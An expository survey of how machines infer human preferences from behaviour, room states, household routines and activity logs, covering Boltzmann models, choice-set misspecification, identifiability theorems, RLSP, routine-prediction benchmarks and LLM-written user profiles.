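Suppose a robot vacuum is about to cross a rug, and its owner can switch it off or do nothing. Letting it continue is worth 1 if the owner doesn't mind and −1 if the owner does, and stopping it is worth 0 either way. With β at 1 and even prior odds, switching it off raises the probability that the owner minds to 0.73, and doing nothing lowers it to 0.27.

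But the owner may not have been watching. If there was only a 10% chance that they were, their doing nothing lowers the probability only to 0.49, so it is hardly any evidence. Switching the robot off still raises the probability to 0.73, because the owner must have noticed the robot to switch it off.

The robot combines several kinds of behaviour by multiplying their probabilities, with a separate β for each kind. A deliberate demonstration might warrant a higher β than a hasty shove. Multiplying is correct only if the acts are independent given the reward function. That condition failed when one visitor caused two changes to the thermostat.

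The kind of feedback a person chooses can itself be informative. Someone who switches a robot off has decided not to correct it or tell it what to do, which suggests that stopping it was the better option. Jeon and colleagues call this choice between kinds of feedback a meta-choice and model it with the same formula.

### When the choice set is wrong

All of these calculations require knowing which options the person really had. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts because its flashy packaging is all they notice. A cheaper pack with more peanuts is on the same shelf. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two packs will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

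More data makes this error worse. If the shopper overlooks the cheap pack every week, the robot counts each purchase as another rejection of it and becomes more certain that the shopper doesn't want it.

In a more extreme version of the heating example, the controller is wrong about which settings the tenant could choose. Suppose a tenant likes 21 degrees, but the landlord has capped the thermostat, so the only options are 17, 18 and 19. The tenant chooses 19. If the controller assumes that the options were 19, 20 and 21, the tenant seems to have picked the coldest setting, and the posterior for the 19-degree type rises to 0.88. With the correct choice set, it would have stayed at 0.5, because both types would choose 19 under the cap.

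Freedman and colleagues tested the effects of such errors in four simulated grids containing lava and a goal. A simulated person demonstrated the best path from their own choice set, and a robot interpreted that path using a different set. The researchers measured regret, which is how much less reward the robot earned than one that knew the true choice set.

Many errors were harmless. The median regret was zero for every type of error, since the robot often chose the same plan it would have chosen without the error. Freedman and colleagues also prove that errors cancel out on average when the person would pick the same option from either of two sets and the robot is equally likely to mistake each set for the other.

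The worst results came when the person's actual options and the options the robot assumed they had each included some that the other lacked, and the best option was one that only the robot thought was available, as with the capped thermostat. Regret could then be ten times the maximum for similar but milder errors. In the most extreme cases, the robot took the demonstration for the worst possible one under the person's true reward function and learned roughly the opposite of what they wanted.

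Even a small misunderstanding about which options a person considered can lead a robot to misjudge their preferences. In another simulation, the person considered only paths that ended at the goal, because that is what "goal" means to most people. The robot treated the goal as one feature among several and assumed that the person had also considered stopping elsewhere. The person crossed some lava to reach the goal. Because the options the robot considered included a path that avoided lava entirely, it drew a badly wrong conclusion from the person's choice.

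The robot can detect some errors. If the person does something outside the robot's choice set, the set must be wrong, and Freedman and colleagues recommend that the robot fall back on a safe default. The peanuts and the capped thermostat would never trigger this check, because in both cases the person's choice is in the robot's choice set.

### People who are ignorant or inconsistent

The Boltzmann model treats mistakes as random, but many are systematic. If someone wants to stop smoking but smokes every day, a model that treats this as random error will infer that they want to smoke. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, therefore infer a person's preferences together with their false beliefs and their susceptibility to temptation.

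Hyperbolic discounting is a model of temptation in which the value of a reward falls steeply over the first short delay and more gently after that. In one version, a reward *d* days away counts for 1/(1 + *d*) of its value. $100 today then beats $110 tomorrow, which counts for only $55. But $110 in 31 days counts for about $3.44, which beats $100 in 30 days, at about $3.23. A person who discounts like this will plan to wait for the larger sum and then change their mind on the thirtieth day.

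People may or may not foresee that they will be tempted. In one example, Alice and Beth both start out, from a distance, preferring a vegetarian café to a doughnut shop. Alice takes the shortest route to the café, which passes the doughnut shop, and gives in when she gets close. Evans and colleagues call her naive because she didn't expect to be tempted. Beth, whom they call sophisticated, does expect it and takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

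A model without temptation can't easily explain Alice's route. If she wanted the café, she should have gone there, and if she wanted a doughnut, she should have gone to the identical shop closer to where she started. Such a model can only explain her behaviour as very noisy. Evans and colleagues' model can also explain it by assuming that Alice is naive and values the café somewhat more than the doughnut, but not so much more that she would have resisted the temptation.

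The program evaluates many combinations of preferences, beliefs, discounting and noise. It calculates how likely each combination would make the observed route, then uses Bayes's rule to work out how probable each combination is given that route. This lets it include explanations other than temptation. If a noodle shop on Beth's route is closed, for example, she may have been heading there, unaware that it was closed, and settled for the café.

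In one case, a person eats at the doughnut shop twice and the café once. The model gives a probability of 0.59 that they prefer the café, because on the way to the café they made a detour that looks like an attempt to avoid temptation. Counting visits alone suggests that they prefer doughnuts. The model's figure rises if it starts with a lower probability of very noisy behaviour.

Evans and colleagues then asked people to interpret the same routes. When 120 participants knew that the person was well informed and had chosen the café before, they rated temptation, or avoiding it, as the best explanation. Another 71 participants, who weren't given that background, wrote their own explanations and mentioned false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation. The model ranked the same three explanations highest.

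Of 50 participants, 54% inferred that the person who ate doughnuts twice preferred the café. Evans and colleagues call this a majority, but the margin of error is seven points, so the true share could easily be half. The experiments show that people don't simply count visits, but they can't show that the inferences were correct, because the walkers were fictional and had no preferences to check against. The researchers call for a better standard than human judgement.

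Allowing for mistakes also makes it harder to reach a firm conclusion. Every bias added to the model is another possible explanation for the same route, so a few actions often fit several quite different preferences.

### What unlimited behaviour leaves open

More observations would narrow down some of these explanations, but Ng and Russell found that many reward functions fit the same behaviour equally well, and more observations would not narrow those down.

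In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) work out which ones for the three standard models of behaviour. The first assumes that people always act optimally, the second is the Boltzmann model for sequences of actions, and the third is a maximum-entropy model in which people seek reward but also keep their behaviour as varied as possible.

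If people follow either of the noisy models, every reward function that fits their behaviour ranks all possible policies in the same order, so the ambiguity is harmless as long as the environment stays the same. If people are always optimal, the reward functions that fit agree on the best policy but can disagree about the others. For example, a resident who always chooses 21 gives no clue about whether 20 or 19 is second best, which matters if the boiler can't reach 21. If the resident sometimes slips and prefers 20 to 19, they will slip to 20 more often.

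Choices made in one environment may not reveal the preferences that matter in another. Suppose a heater has a single "boost" button that leaves the bedroom at either 21 or 23 degrees, with equal probability, until morning. One resident assigns a value of 2 to 21 degrees and 0 to 23 degrees, and another assigns the reverse. Pressing the button is worth 1 on average to both, so they press it equally often, and a controller can't distinguish their preferences from button presses alone. If the landlord then installs an accurate thermostat, the two residents will want different settings, and the controller will have no basis for choosing the right one for each.

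In Skalse and Abate's own example, two reward functions both favour going right on a slippery grid, where an attempt to move right may also carry a person diagonally up or down. When the floor stops being slippery, the two become exact opposites, with one favouring right and the other left. Skalse and Abate prove that, for all three models, any change in how actions lead to outcomes, even a slight one, can make reward functions that fitted the old behaviour differ as much as two reward functions can.

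This qualifies one of the main arguments for learning reward functions, which is that they still apply when a person moves to a draughty house. Although the resident's true reward function still applies in the new house, the one that a controller inferred in the old flat may not, even if it predicted everything the resident did there.

### Wrong models of behaviour

The theorems so far assume that the model of behaviour is correct. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) examines what happens when it is not. The assumption of optimal behaviour tolerates no error. The Boltzmann model still identifies the best policy if people behave in some other way, provided that they sometimes take every action and take the best ones most often. But it gets the whole ranking of policies right only if it is wrong about nothing except the value of β.

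The condition that a person's best actions be their most frequent ones is easily met when mistakes are random slips, but systematic mistakes violate it. For example, a smoker who would rather quit takes the worse action every day by smoking.

The standard models all assume that people understand how their environment works. They will therefore infer the wrong preferences from the thermostat settings of residents who hold the valve theory, the belief that a higher setting heats a room faster.

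The models are equally sensitive to the discount factor, the number by which they multiply a reward for each step of delay. Skalse and Abate have proved that a small error in this number can do more than slight damage, although in 2023 they expected that it probably would not.

For example, suppose a walker can go home directly or through a square. A reward function might add 90 points for entering the square and deduct 100 for leaving it one step later. With a discount factor of 0.9, the deduction counts for 90 and the two cancel out, so this function fits the walker's behaviour exactly as well as one without these two terms. With a factor of 0.85, the deduction counts for only 85, so the detour seems to be worth five extra points, which could outweigh a real preference for the short way home.

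The standard models all use a constant discount factor, but Alice and the people who take $100 today discount hyperbolically. So the models make some error of this kind whenever they are applied to such people.

These theorems rule out a general guarantee, but they concern the worst case and don't show how often an ordinary thermostat will get things wrong. Few people have a preference that rewards them for entering a square and penalises them for leaving it, and Skalse and Abate acknowledge that some of the counterexamples disappear if the reward function is known to be of a simple kind. Another of their results, that tiny errors in measuring behaviour can badly distort the inferred reward, depends on people who are almost indifferent. If a resident chooses 19 and 21 almost equally often, a small sampling error can reverse the inferred ranking, but the mistake will matter little to the resident.

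### The perverse planner

The problem is deeper when the observer also doesn't know how a person turns preferences into actions. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) call this process the person's planner. The planner takes a reward function and produces a policy, and it includes all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the policy and has to infer both the planner and the reward function from it.

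Without some restriction on the planner, any reward function fits any behaviour. A resident who always turns the dial to 21 may like 21 and plan perfectly. They may hate 21 and always pick what is worst for them. Or they may not care and choose 21 out of habit.

If a planner *p* with reward *R* produces some behaviour, then the reversed planner with reward −*R* produces the same behaviour, because the two reversals cancel. In the Boltzmann formula, for example, changing the sign of both β and *R* leaves their product the same, so all the probabilities stay the same. Requiring β to be positive excludes the perverse resident, but nothing in the resident's behaviour supports that assumption.

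Watching the person in more situations does not help. Armstrong and Mindermann assume an observer who already knows what the person would do in every situation, and the perverse planner still matches all of that behavior. They also use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever a machine decides to do for the person, some reward function compatible with the person's behavior makes the machine's loss at least half the worst possible loss.

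Preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists do when several theories fit the data, is not enough to rule out absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. By this measure, the perverse explanation is only slightly more complex than the sensible one, since it adds little more than two minus signs. Some absurd explanations, such as "this person wants nothing and just follows this policy", are close to the simplest possible.

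The sensible explanation is probably longer than these because it has to describe human error in detail, including why irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann do not prove that it is longer, but they argue for it from the variety of human biases, disagreements about what counts as rational, and the long failure to find a simple theory. Their results also depend on using a reasonable programming language. One could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is very short, but that would only hide the missing assumption in the choice of language.

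### Ways to narrow the possibilities

Observing people in varied situations solves part of the problem. The two residents with the boost button are easy to tell apart once each has used an accurate thermostat. More generally, if people act optimally, watching them in environments that work in enough different ways can reveal the reward function up to its scale and starting point, which don't affect the ranking. A household controller rarely gets such variety, because it operates in one flat with one boiler. Variety also doesn't help against the perverse planner, so the approach depends on already knowing how people turn preferences into actions.

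To infer preferences from choices, Armstrong and Mindermann propose using normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. People must already share some of these, because they constantly judge each other's wishes and errors and often agree. Evans and colleagues' model contains several, including the assumption that someone who takes a detour around a doughnut shop is probably trying to resist temptation. An engineer can also exclude strange reward functions with a prior, either written by hand or taken from a language model.

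Assumptions about people's behaviour don't have to be perfect to be useful. Skalse and Abate cite an experimental study in which wrong models of behaviour caused large errors in the inferred reward, but improving the models reduced them. Learning people's biases from data is harder. In another study they cite, researchers learned the model of behaviour and the reward function in separate steps and ran into serious practical difficulties.

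Other kinds of evidence can also help. If the resident with the boost button mentions that the bedroom was stuffy at 23 degrees, the controller can learn from one sentence what it could not learn from a year of button presses. But a statement is also behaviour, and a resident might say the opposite of what they mean, so the controller has to assume that people usually mean what they say about their own comfort. That assumption is much easier to defend than a complete theory of how people use a thermostat.

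## Inferring preferences from arranged rooms and household routines

The people who live in a home have been making choices there for years, and some of those choices have left traces. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues argue in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019) that a newly arrived robot can learn about the residents' preferences from the state of a room, before it watches anyone act in it.

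In the main example in "Preferences Implicit in the State of the World", Alice tells a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention the vase in the way. She has been walking through the room for some time, and the vase is still intact. If she didn't care about vases, she would probably have broken it by now, so the robot can infer that she has been walking around it on purpose. The room also has a carpet, which is much weaker evidence of her preferences because it would look the same whether or not she liked walking on it.

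Arranged rooms and household routines are most useful for learning preferences that people forget to mention. People tell a robot what task to do but leave out many things it should not do along the way. Some researchers have tried to prevent these unwanted actions by penalising a robot for the changes it makes, but this can also stop it from making changes that people want.

### From one room to many possible pasts

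Shah and colleagues call their algorithm Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, or RLSP. It describes a situation by its features, such as the number of broken vases and whether Alice is standing on a carpet. It searches for weights, θ, that represent how much Alice likes or dislikes each feature. It assumes that she acted in the room for *T* steps before the robot arrived, and that she chose her actions according to a maximum-entropy model like the one researchers use for drivers' routes.

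1. **The unknown past.** The robot observes only the present state, *s*₀. It doesn't know what Alice did, and usually doesn't know where she started, so it assigns probabilities to the possible starting states.
2. **The possible histories.** A history is a sequence of states and actions that ends in *s*₀. Its probability is the probability of its starting state, multiplied at every step by the probability that Alice would take that action and the probability that the action would have that result.
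3. **The likelihood of the present state.** The robot adds up these probabilities: *p*(*s*₀ | θ) = Σ *p*(history | θ). Weights that make the room as it stands more likely are better weights.
4. **The update.** For each history, the algorithm compares the features along the way with those that the current weights predict from the same starting point. It averages the differences, counting a history more if it is a more probable explanation of the present state, and shifts the weights in that direction. If the plausible histories contain fewer broken vases than the weights predict, the weight on broken vases goes down. The algorithm then repeats the calculation with the new weights.

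In a simplified version of the example, suppose Alice has crossed the room three times. Each time, she could walk straight through and break the vase, or go around it with no extra effort. Only one of the eight possible histories leaves the vase whole. If she doesn't care about the vase, she picks either route with probability 0.5, and the vase survives with probability 0.125. If she cares and goes around nine times out of ten, it survives with probability 0.73. Starting from even odds, the intact vase raises the probability that she cares to 0.85, and after ten crossings it would be above 0.99. But if the vase arrived after her last crossing, finding it intact is no evidence of whether she cares.

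RLSP produces a single best estimate of the weights, not a full posterior. Shah and colleagues also tried sampling from the posterior, but found it noisy and slow. The robot then adds the inferred reward to the reward for its instructions, using a number to set the balance between them. The two rewards can conflict because the inferred reward usually favours leaving the room as it is, while the instructions usually require a change.

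### What RLSP got right and what it has to know

Shah and colleagues tested RLSP in five small grid worlds. They compared it with a robot that followed its instructions literally and with two kinds of penalty, one for any change in the room's features and one for actions that made some situations harder to reach than if the robot had done nothing.

RLSP and both penalties protected the vase in Alice's room. In a second room, a toy train ran around a track, and the robot could break it by stepping on it. The penalty on changes led the robot to break the train immediately, because a broken train stays in one place. RLSP and the reachability penalty avoided this.

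RLSP did better than the penalties when the robot needed to act to satisfy Alice's preferences. In one world with apple trees, a basket already held two apples and the robot had no instructions. RLSP inferred that Alice wanted apples in the basket, so the robot picked more. In another, a train needed a new battery to keep running, but the robot's instructions mentioned only the door. Both penalties discouraged the robot from using up a battery. RLSP took into account that one battery was already gone and the train was still running, so the robot delivered the other battery. RLSP also inferred that Alice disliked batteries, because the final state looks almost the same whether she was using them up or wanted to get rid of them.

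RLSP failed when the vase was far from any route Alice would have taken. The intact vase was then no evidence of what she wanted, and the robot broke it on the way to its own goal. Surprisingly, the robot avoided the vase when it didn't know where Alice had started. It reached the right answer partly by considering routes she never took, from starting points where her shortest path would have broken the vase.

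Before the algorithm can run, someone has to choose the features and supply an accurate model of how actions change the room. Without that model, the robot can't tell whether a person arranged something or it would have ended up that way anyway. The robot also needs a rough idea of how long Alice has been there. If it assumes too short a time, it can't narrow down her goals, because so few actions could have served many of them. If it assumes too long a time, it still learns what to avoid, but it underestimates her interest in unfinished jobs. For example, if she has collected two apples and the robot assumes she had 100 steps, it infers that she hardly wanted apples.

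Adding up every possible past is also impractical in anything much larger than a grid. A 2021 extension of RLSP instead learns its own features and models that run backwards to simulate what a person probably did to reach the present state. In MuJoCo, a physics simulator, it could reproduce a particular skill after seeing a single state. However, that state came from a policy that performed the skill optimally, and few real rooms result from optimal behaviour.

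### Learning a household's routine

A robot that stays in a home can watch the arrangement change. Researchers usually record each day as a log of moved objects: the toothpaste at 6:20, a bowl from the cupboard to the table at 8:10, then oatmeal and milk at 8:20. The robot has to predict which object the resident will move next, and where, so that it can move the object first.

Counting works surprisingly well. Gonzalez, Shovo and Ayub (2026), in *Personalized and Robust Proactive Robot Assistance with Uncertainty-Guided LLM Reasoning*, estimate the probability of the next object as

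P(next object | recent objects, activity) = times it followed them / times any object followed them

If a bowl, a spoon and milk have come before cereal on six mornings and before oatmeal on four, the program gives cereal a probability of 0.6. When the exact sequence is new, it looks at a shorter one. Its predictions were graded by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a program predicts wrongly or misses things. This simple method scored 0.72, against 0.74 for a neural network called SLaTe-PRO, and trained in about eight seconds, compared with three hours for the network. A language model with no record of the household scored 0.00 at predicting objects.

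Both methods learned from simulated days. *Proactive Robot Assistance via Spatio-Temporal Object Modeling* (2022) introduced the HOMER dataset, which combined typical schedules with separately collected descriptions of how to carry out each activity. *Predicting Routine Object Usage for Proactive Robot Assistance* (Patel, Prakash and Chernova, 2023) introduced a more varied version, HOMER+, in which a resident might have cereal one day and oatmeal the next.

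That variety limits prediction. Patel and colleagues' SLaTe-PRO scored 0.97 for one resident's toothpaste, which moved at almost the same time every day, but 0.43 for objects in the least regular activities. Often nothing in the log indicated whether breakfast would be cereal or oatmeal, so even a perfect model could not have predicted this reliably. Letting the robot ask a question raised the score for irregular activities to 0.49, but the robot could still misinterpret the answer. If told that the resident did not want cereal, it might fetch oatmeal for someone who was skipping breakfast.

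### What happens when the robot joins in

Those scores come from replaying a fixed record, in which the resident carries on as if the robot weren't there. Patel and Chernova (2026), in *Robots That Take Initiative*, tested robots whose actions changed what happened next. Their simulated resident follows a day from HOMER+ but skips any move the robot has already made correctly. When the robot makes any other move, the simulation uses a language model to choose whether the resident leaves the object there, puts it back or carries it to where it is needed.

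They also built a method called GAP (grounding, anticipation and planning). A language model first divides each day's log into activities and names them. It might rename "cereal for breakfast" as "cereal or oatmeal breakfast" once oatmeal appears. GAP then learns which moves tend to follow each other within each activity. During the day, it keeps many competing guesses about what the resident is doing and updates them after every move, while a neural network predicts the next activity and when it will start. A planner uses these predictions to choose moves that seem timely, and it holds back those the resident has recently rejected.

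The comparison included SLaTe-PRO, a method called STREAK designed for changing routines, and a language model given up to 14 days of logs. It also included an "oracle" that was given the resident's future moves but could act only one time step ahead. In this table, net moves saved are the moves the robot spared the resident minus those the resident made to undo its mistakes. Disrupted moves are those the resident had to make from an unexpected place. Both are percentages of the moves the resident would have made alone.

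| Method | Net moves saved | Moves disrupted | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLaTe-PRO | 2.1% | 18.1% | 0.22 |
| STREAK | −159.9% | 10.6% | 0.00 |
| Language model alone | −174.5% | 62.1% | 0.08 |
| GAP | 17.7% | 11.7% | 0.39 |
| Oracle | 44.4% | 8.2% | 0.62 |

On fixed records, SLaTe-PRO had scored 0.63 and STREAK 0.68. Once they could act, their mistakes left objects in places that rarely appeared in the original logs, which led to more mistakes. A resident would have been much better off with no robot than with STREAK. GAP did better partly because it works with whole activities. If the resident eats cereal at the counter because the robot left the bowl there, GAP can still recognise the activity as breakfast.

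GAP made many errors too. When it helped with an activity already under way, 62% of its moves were useful, and when it prepared for one that had not begun, 53% were. It did better with a simpler resident who followed a script and did not respond to the robot, saving 30.8% of moves. The size of the benefit therefore depends on how people react to a robot's mistakes. Patel and Chernova say their simulation needs to be checked in studies with real users.

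The measure also gives every saved move equal value. Patel and Chernova acknowledge that people enjoy some chores more than others, but their tests leave this out. If a resident likes making coffee in the morning, a robot still gets credit for doing it instead.

### From a few examples to an unstated preference

People who eat an apple at the same time of day may differ in whether they want it washed, cut or put on a particular table. Xu, Yang and colleagues, in *Inferring the Unspoken* (first posted in 2025, revised in 2026), tested whether AI models can infer such preferences from a few examples and then act on them.

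The benchmark contains 290 preferences in simulated homes. The main experiments cover preferences about how to handle and store things, such as keeping perishable food in the fridge, and about the order of tasks. In each test, a model receives three unlabelled demonstrations and then a vague instruction in a new room. The demonstrations contain several patterns, so the model also has to work out which one is relevant.

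Xu and colleagues compared three conditions. In the first, the model planned directly from the demonstrations. In the second, it wrote down the preference it had inferred and then planned. In the third, it received the correct preference. Each score is the average number of actions one would have to add, remove or replace to turn the model's plan into the correct one, so lower is better.

| Model and type of preference | Planned directly | Inferred preference first | Received correct preference |
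|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, handling and storage | 8.72 | 4.28 | 0.16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, order of tasks | 24.51 | 12.57 | 10.24 |
| GPT-5.5, handling and storage | 6.07 | 2.41 | 0.14 |
| GPT-5.5, order of tasks | 21.92 | 12.48 | 9.77 |

Gemini worked from video, while GPT-5.5 received an exact written record of objects and actions, so the difference between their results partly reflects how hard it is to interpret video.

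Xu and colleagues conclude that the main problem is inferring the preference, not planning. The figures clearly support this for handling and storage, where almost all the remaining error disappears when the model knows the correct preference. They support it less well for the order of tasks, where Gemini's plans needed about ten changes even with the correct preference. Most of the error left in the two-step method there comes from planning.

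Writing the preference down explains only part of the second condition's improvement. Most of the improvement came from asking a model to consider the person's preference while planning. One older video model, EILEV, gained almost nothing from the two-step method.

Some of the preferences were easy to guess without evidence about the person. GPT-5.5 named 82% of the handling and storage preferences correctly with no demonstrations, and demonstrations raised this only to 92%. For the order of tasks, demonstrations raised its accuracy from 19% to 78%, which is much stronger evidence that the model learned something from the behaviour. Gemini got the order of tasks right 68% of the time when it was tested in the same room as the demonstrations and 52% of the time in a different room, so it seems to have learned some details of the room along with the person's rule.

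### When the usual is not what people want

All these methods treat what is usual as evidence of what people want. The simulated homes can't test that assumption, because their residents have no wishes beyond the routines and rules that researchers gave them. *An Agentic Framework for Proactive Robots with Procedural Assistance Memory* (2026) describes a robot that learns how to help someone at a desk. The robot's instructions build in the same assumption by defining the storage area as the corner where things like cereal and milk are normally kept.

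Suppose a pile of laundry has been on a chair for a week. The resident may hate it but be too tired to deal with it. RLSP can't account for this exhaustion, because its reward depends on the state of the room and not on the effort of changing it. As with the apples, the longer the laundry stays, the less the resident will seem to mind it.

The resident may not have caused the mess, either. Gonzalez and colleagues used a language model to add plausible disturbances to HOMER+, such as a dog pushing a cup or a toddler dropping a spoon on the floor. With toddler disturbances, SLaTe-PRO's score for predicting activities fell from 0.78 to 0.64, while their method, which combines counting with a language model, stayed at 0.80. But a model can predict where an object will be without identifying where people want it. If the toddler drops a spoon every morning, a good model will predict a spoon on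 the floor, even though nobody wants the robot to put it there.

Sometimes an arrangement is the best a person can manage. A man might keep a heavy casserole dish on the worktop because he can't lift it onto the shelf. If RLSP's model of the home includes this limit, every possible history leaves the dish on the worktop, and the robot correctly learns nothing about where he wants it. If the model assumes he could have lifted it, the robot can wrongly infer that he wants it on the worktop, the same kind of error as that of the controller that didn't know about the landlord's cap on the thermostat. If the robot can lift the dish, copying the old arrangement would leave it on the worktop because of a limit that no longer applies.

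The opposite can happen too, when people want something but have never had to do anything to get it. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen in the air. People want it there, but their actions didn't put it there, so RLSP would not infer the preference.

Habits make preferences hard to infer even when people are free to choose. McLaurin, Gardner and colleagues (2024), in *Do people rely more on habits when sleepy?*, describe habitual behaviour as a response that a familiar cue triggers automatically. In *Do habits always override intentions?*, people with stronger snacking habits ate more snacks over two weeks, and people who intended to avoid snacks ate fewer. Habit strength and the intention to avoid snacks had only a weak negative correlation, which suggests that some participants had a snacking habit they intended to resist. A log of moved objects would show that someone fetched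 crisps, but not that they had intended to avoid them. A robot that brought crisps to the sofa every evening could score well on prediction and on moves saved while making it harder for the person to stop snacking.

In a shared home, the arrangement of objects may reflect whoever moved them last. If one resident puts shoes on a rack and another leaves them by the door, a robot that averages their behaviour may satisfy neither. Shah and colleagues suggest separating the conditions that everyone maintains, such as intact vases, from each person's tasks. That could help a robot learn what to leave alone, but it would not settle the disagreement about shoes. Patel and Chernova say that a robot would need some order of priority among residents, and that relatives, carers or doctors might add requirements.

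A robot may not know whose things it is moving. *EgoAsk* (Hu, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that recognises several cups but doesn't know which one belongs to the person who said "put my cup back". The system uses smart glasses to share the wearer's view with the robot, which asks about objects while the person is using them. In a study with 18 people tidying a simulated home, 11 preferred this to answering questions afterwards or deciding for themselves what to teach. Some said the questions interrupted them, and overall workload did not differ significantly between the three approaches.

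## Written user profiles built from activity logs

A heating controller can store a preference as a temperature, but a person's taste in emails is too complicated for that. Many recent systems therefore describe each user in ordinary sentences, stored in a user profile that the system consults when it acts. A language model reads a record of what the person did and writes down what it infers about them. When the person next asks for something, the system searches the profile for relevant sentences and adds them to the prompt, the text a model receives before it answers. The model's parameters don't change, so one model can serve any number of people, each with their own profile.

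### Learning from edited drafts

In *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024) studied a writing assistant whose drafts users correct before sending. Their framework, PRELUDE, assumes that the edits are driven by a hidden preference that a short phrase can describe and that may differ between situations. They decided against fine-tuning a model for each user because it would be expensive and could invalidate the safety tests on the original model.

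Their algorithm, CIPHER, would handle an email roughly like this:

1. Alex asks for an email telling a friend about a move. CIPHER has no history to use, so the model writes: "Dear Sam, I am writing to let you know that I have moved. Kind regards, Alex."
2. Alex changes this to "Hi Sam, I have moved!" and sends it.
3. CIPHER calculates the edit cost, the smallest number of tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the draft into the final version. Counting whole words and ignoring punctuation, the cost here is 12, made up of 11 deletions and one replacement.
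4. Because the cost is above a set threshold, CIPHER asks the language model what preference would explain the edit. The answer might be "informal, short, no closing".
5. CIPHER stores this phrase with an embedding of the request. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar content have similar lists.
6. When Alex wants to tell another friend some news, CIPHER finds the past requests with the most similar embeddings. The model merges their preferences into one description and follows it in the new draft.

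When Alex writes a progress report for a manager, the system should retrieve preferences from earlier reports. But when Alex emails the manager about a move, the system might retrieve the style Alex uses with friends, because the content is so similar.

If Alex sends a draft almost unchanged, CIPHER stores another copy of the preference it used for that draft. It doesn't prompt the model to explain the edit, because the output would be that Alex has no preference. This is practical, but it treats a lack of substantial edits as approval. Alex may have been in a hurry, and CIPHER could then have stored a wrong guess twice.

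In the main tests, GPT-4 simulated a user with a different hidden preference for each type of document. These preferences included short, informal emails to friends and structured, respectful reports to superiors. The table shows the average edit cost per document across 200 emails and 200 summaries.

| Method | Emails | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 156 | 241 |
| One preference for all documents, updated continually | 134 | 290 |
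| Similar past edits placed in the prompt | 162 | 193 |
| CIPHER, merging five past preferences | 50 | 165 |
| True preference supplied | 9 | 33 |

A version of CIPHER with a different embedding model reduced the editing needed for emails further, to 42 tokens, or 73% less than without learning. For summaries, using a single preference for everything was worse than no learning, probably because a style that suits one kind of document can be very wrong for another. Placing past edits in the prompt used almost six times as many tokens for emails as CIPHER did, since whole drafts are much longer than descriptions of them.

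The descriptions were often wrong. For emails, the description CIPHER used was closest to the correct preference only 36% to 49% of the time, depending on the version, compared with 25% for guessing. The version that reduced editing the most had the lowest accuracy. Less editing is therefore a sign that the assistant is more useful, but not that its description of the user is correct.

Gao and colleagues also asked three people to edit summaries. The editors left 60% of CIPHER's summaries unchanged, compared with 77% when the model was given the true preference. But the researchers had assigned the editors these preferences, so the test doesn't show how well CIPHER would learn their own.

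### From screenshots to statements about a person

A writing assistant learns only from drafts, but the system in *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) records much more of what someone does on a computer. Lumière, an earlier system that Eric Horvitz also worked on, could consider only problems that its designers had listed in advance. A general user model, or GUM, can contain any statement that a language model can write, and it builds these statements in five steps.

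1. **Observe.** When the user types or clicks, the program takes a screenshot. A model that handles both images and text describes what changed on the screen and what the user did.
2. **Audit.** Another check tries to block anything the user would not expect the system to keep.
3. **Propose.** A language model explains what the observation suggests and then writes statements about the user, which the paper calls propositions. A wedding invitation might produce "User is invited to friend's wedding" with a confidence of 1.0, and a guess that the user needs to buy or rent a suit with a confidence of 0.4. Each proposition also gets a score for how quickly it will go out of date.
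4. **Retrieve.** The system searches for older propositions on the same subject, and a model sorts them into identical, similar and unrelated.
5. **Revise.** The model rewrites the related propositions and their confidence levels in the light of the new evidence.

In one example, the system recorded that a user looked at ice cream recipes while writing, and then that the user sent some of the recipes to a colleague during a meeting. Both propositions had a confidence of 6 out of 10. The revised version, that ice cream recipes regularly distract the user, had a confidence of 10. The heating controller's posterior follows from an explicit assumption about how residents choose, but the model generates these confidence ratings directly, so nothing guarantees that two propositions rated 6 justify a revised one rated 10.

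To test the confidence levels, Shaikh and colleagues had 18 people run their last 200 emails through the system. Each person then judged 30 propositions, ten from the full system and ten from each of two simpler versions. They accepted 76% of the full system's propositions, including all of those with the highest confidence. They accepted 73% and 74% of the simpler versions' propositions, so retrieving and revising older propositions made no clear difference to accuracy. Participants did prefer the full system's propositions in direct comparisons. Some propositions were easy to accept, such as the claim that someone valued their privacy.

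The researchers used the Brier score to measure calibration, or how well confidence matches accuracy. The score is the average squared difference between the system's confidence in a proposition and the outcome, counted as 1 if the proposition is true and 0 if it is false, so lower is better. The full system scored 0.17, much better than the 0.36 for a version without retrieval. But a system that gave every proposition a confidence of 0.76 would have done almost as well, scoring about 0.18. Most of the full system's errors came from too little confidence, which is safer than too much for a program that may act on its guesses.

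### An assistant that offers help unasked

Shaikh and colleagues used the profile to build Gumbo, an assistant that makes suggestions without waiting for a request. After the wedding invitation, it looked for somewhere in Chicago to rent a suit within the user's budget. It can research a suggestion in advance but is meant to avoid irreversible actions, such as placing an order.

Gumbo decides whether to show a suggestion by weighing the probability that it is useful, *P*, against three estimates. *B* is the benefit of a useful suggestion, *F* is the cost of an unwanted interruption, and *M* is the cost of failing to offer something useful. Interrupting is better than staying silent when

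*PB* − (1 − *P*)*F* > −*PM*

which is the same as *P* > *F*/(*B* + *F* + *M*). If *B* is 5, *F* is 3 and *M* is 2, for example, Gumbo should speak up whenever *P* is above 0.3. A language model estimates all four numbers from the profile. Too many suggestions still passed this test, because it considers each one separately, so the researchers limited Gumbo to one a minute.

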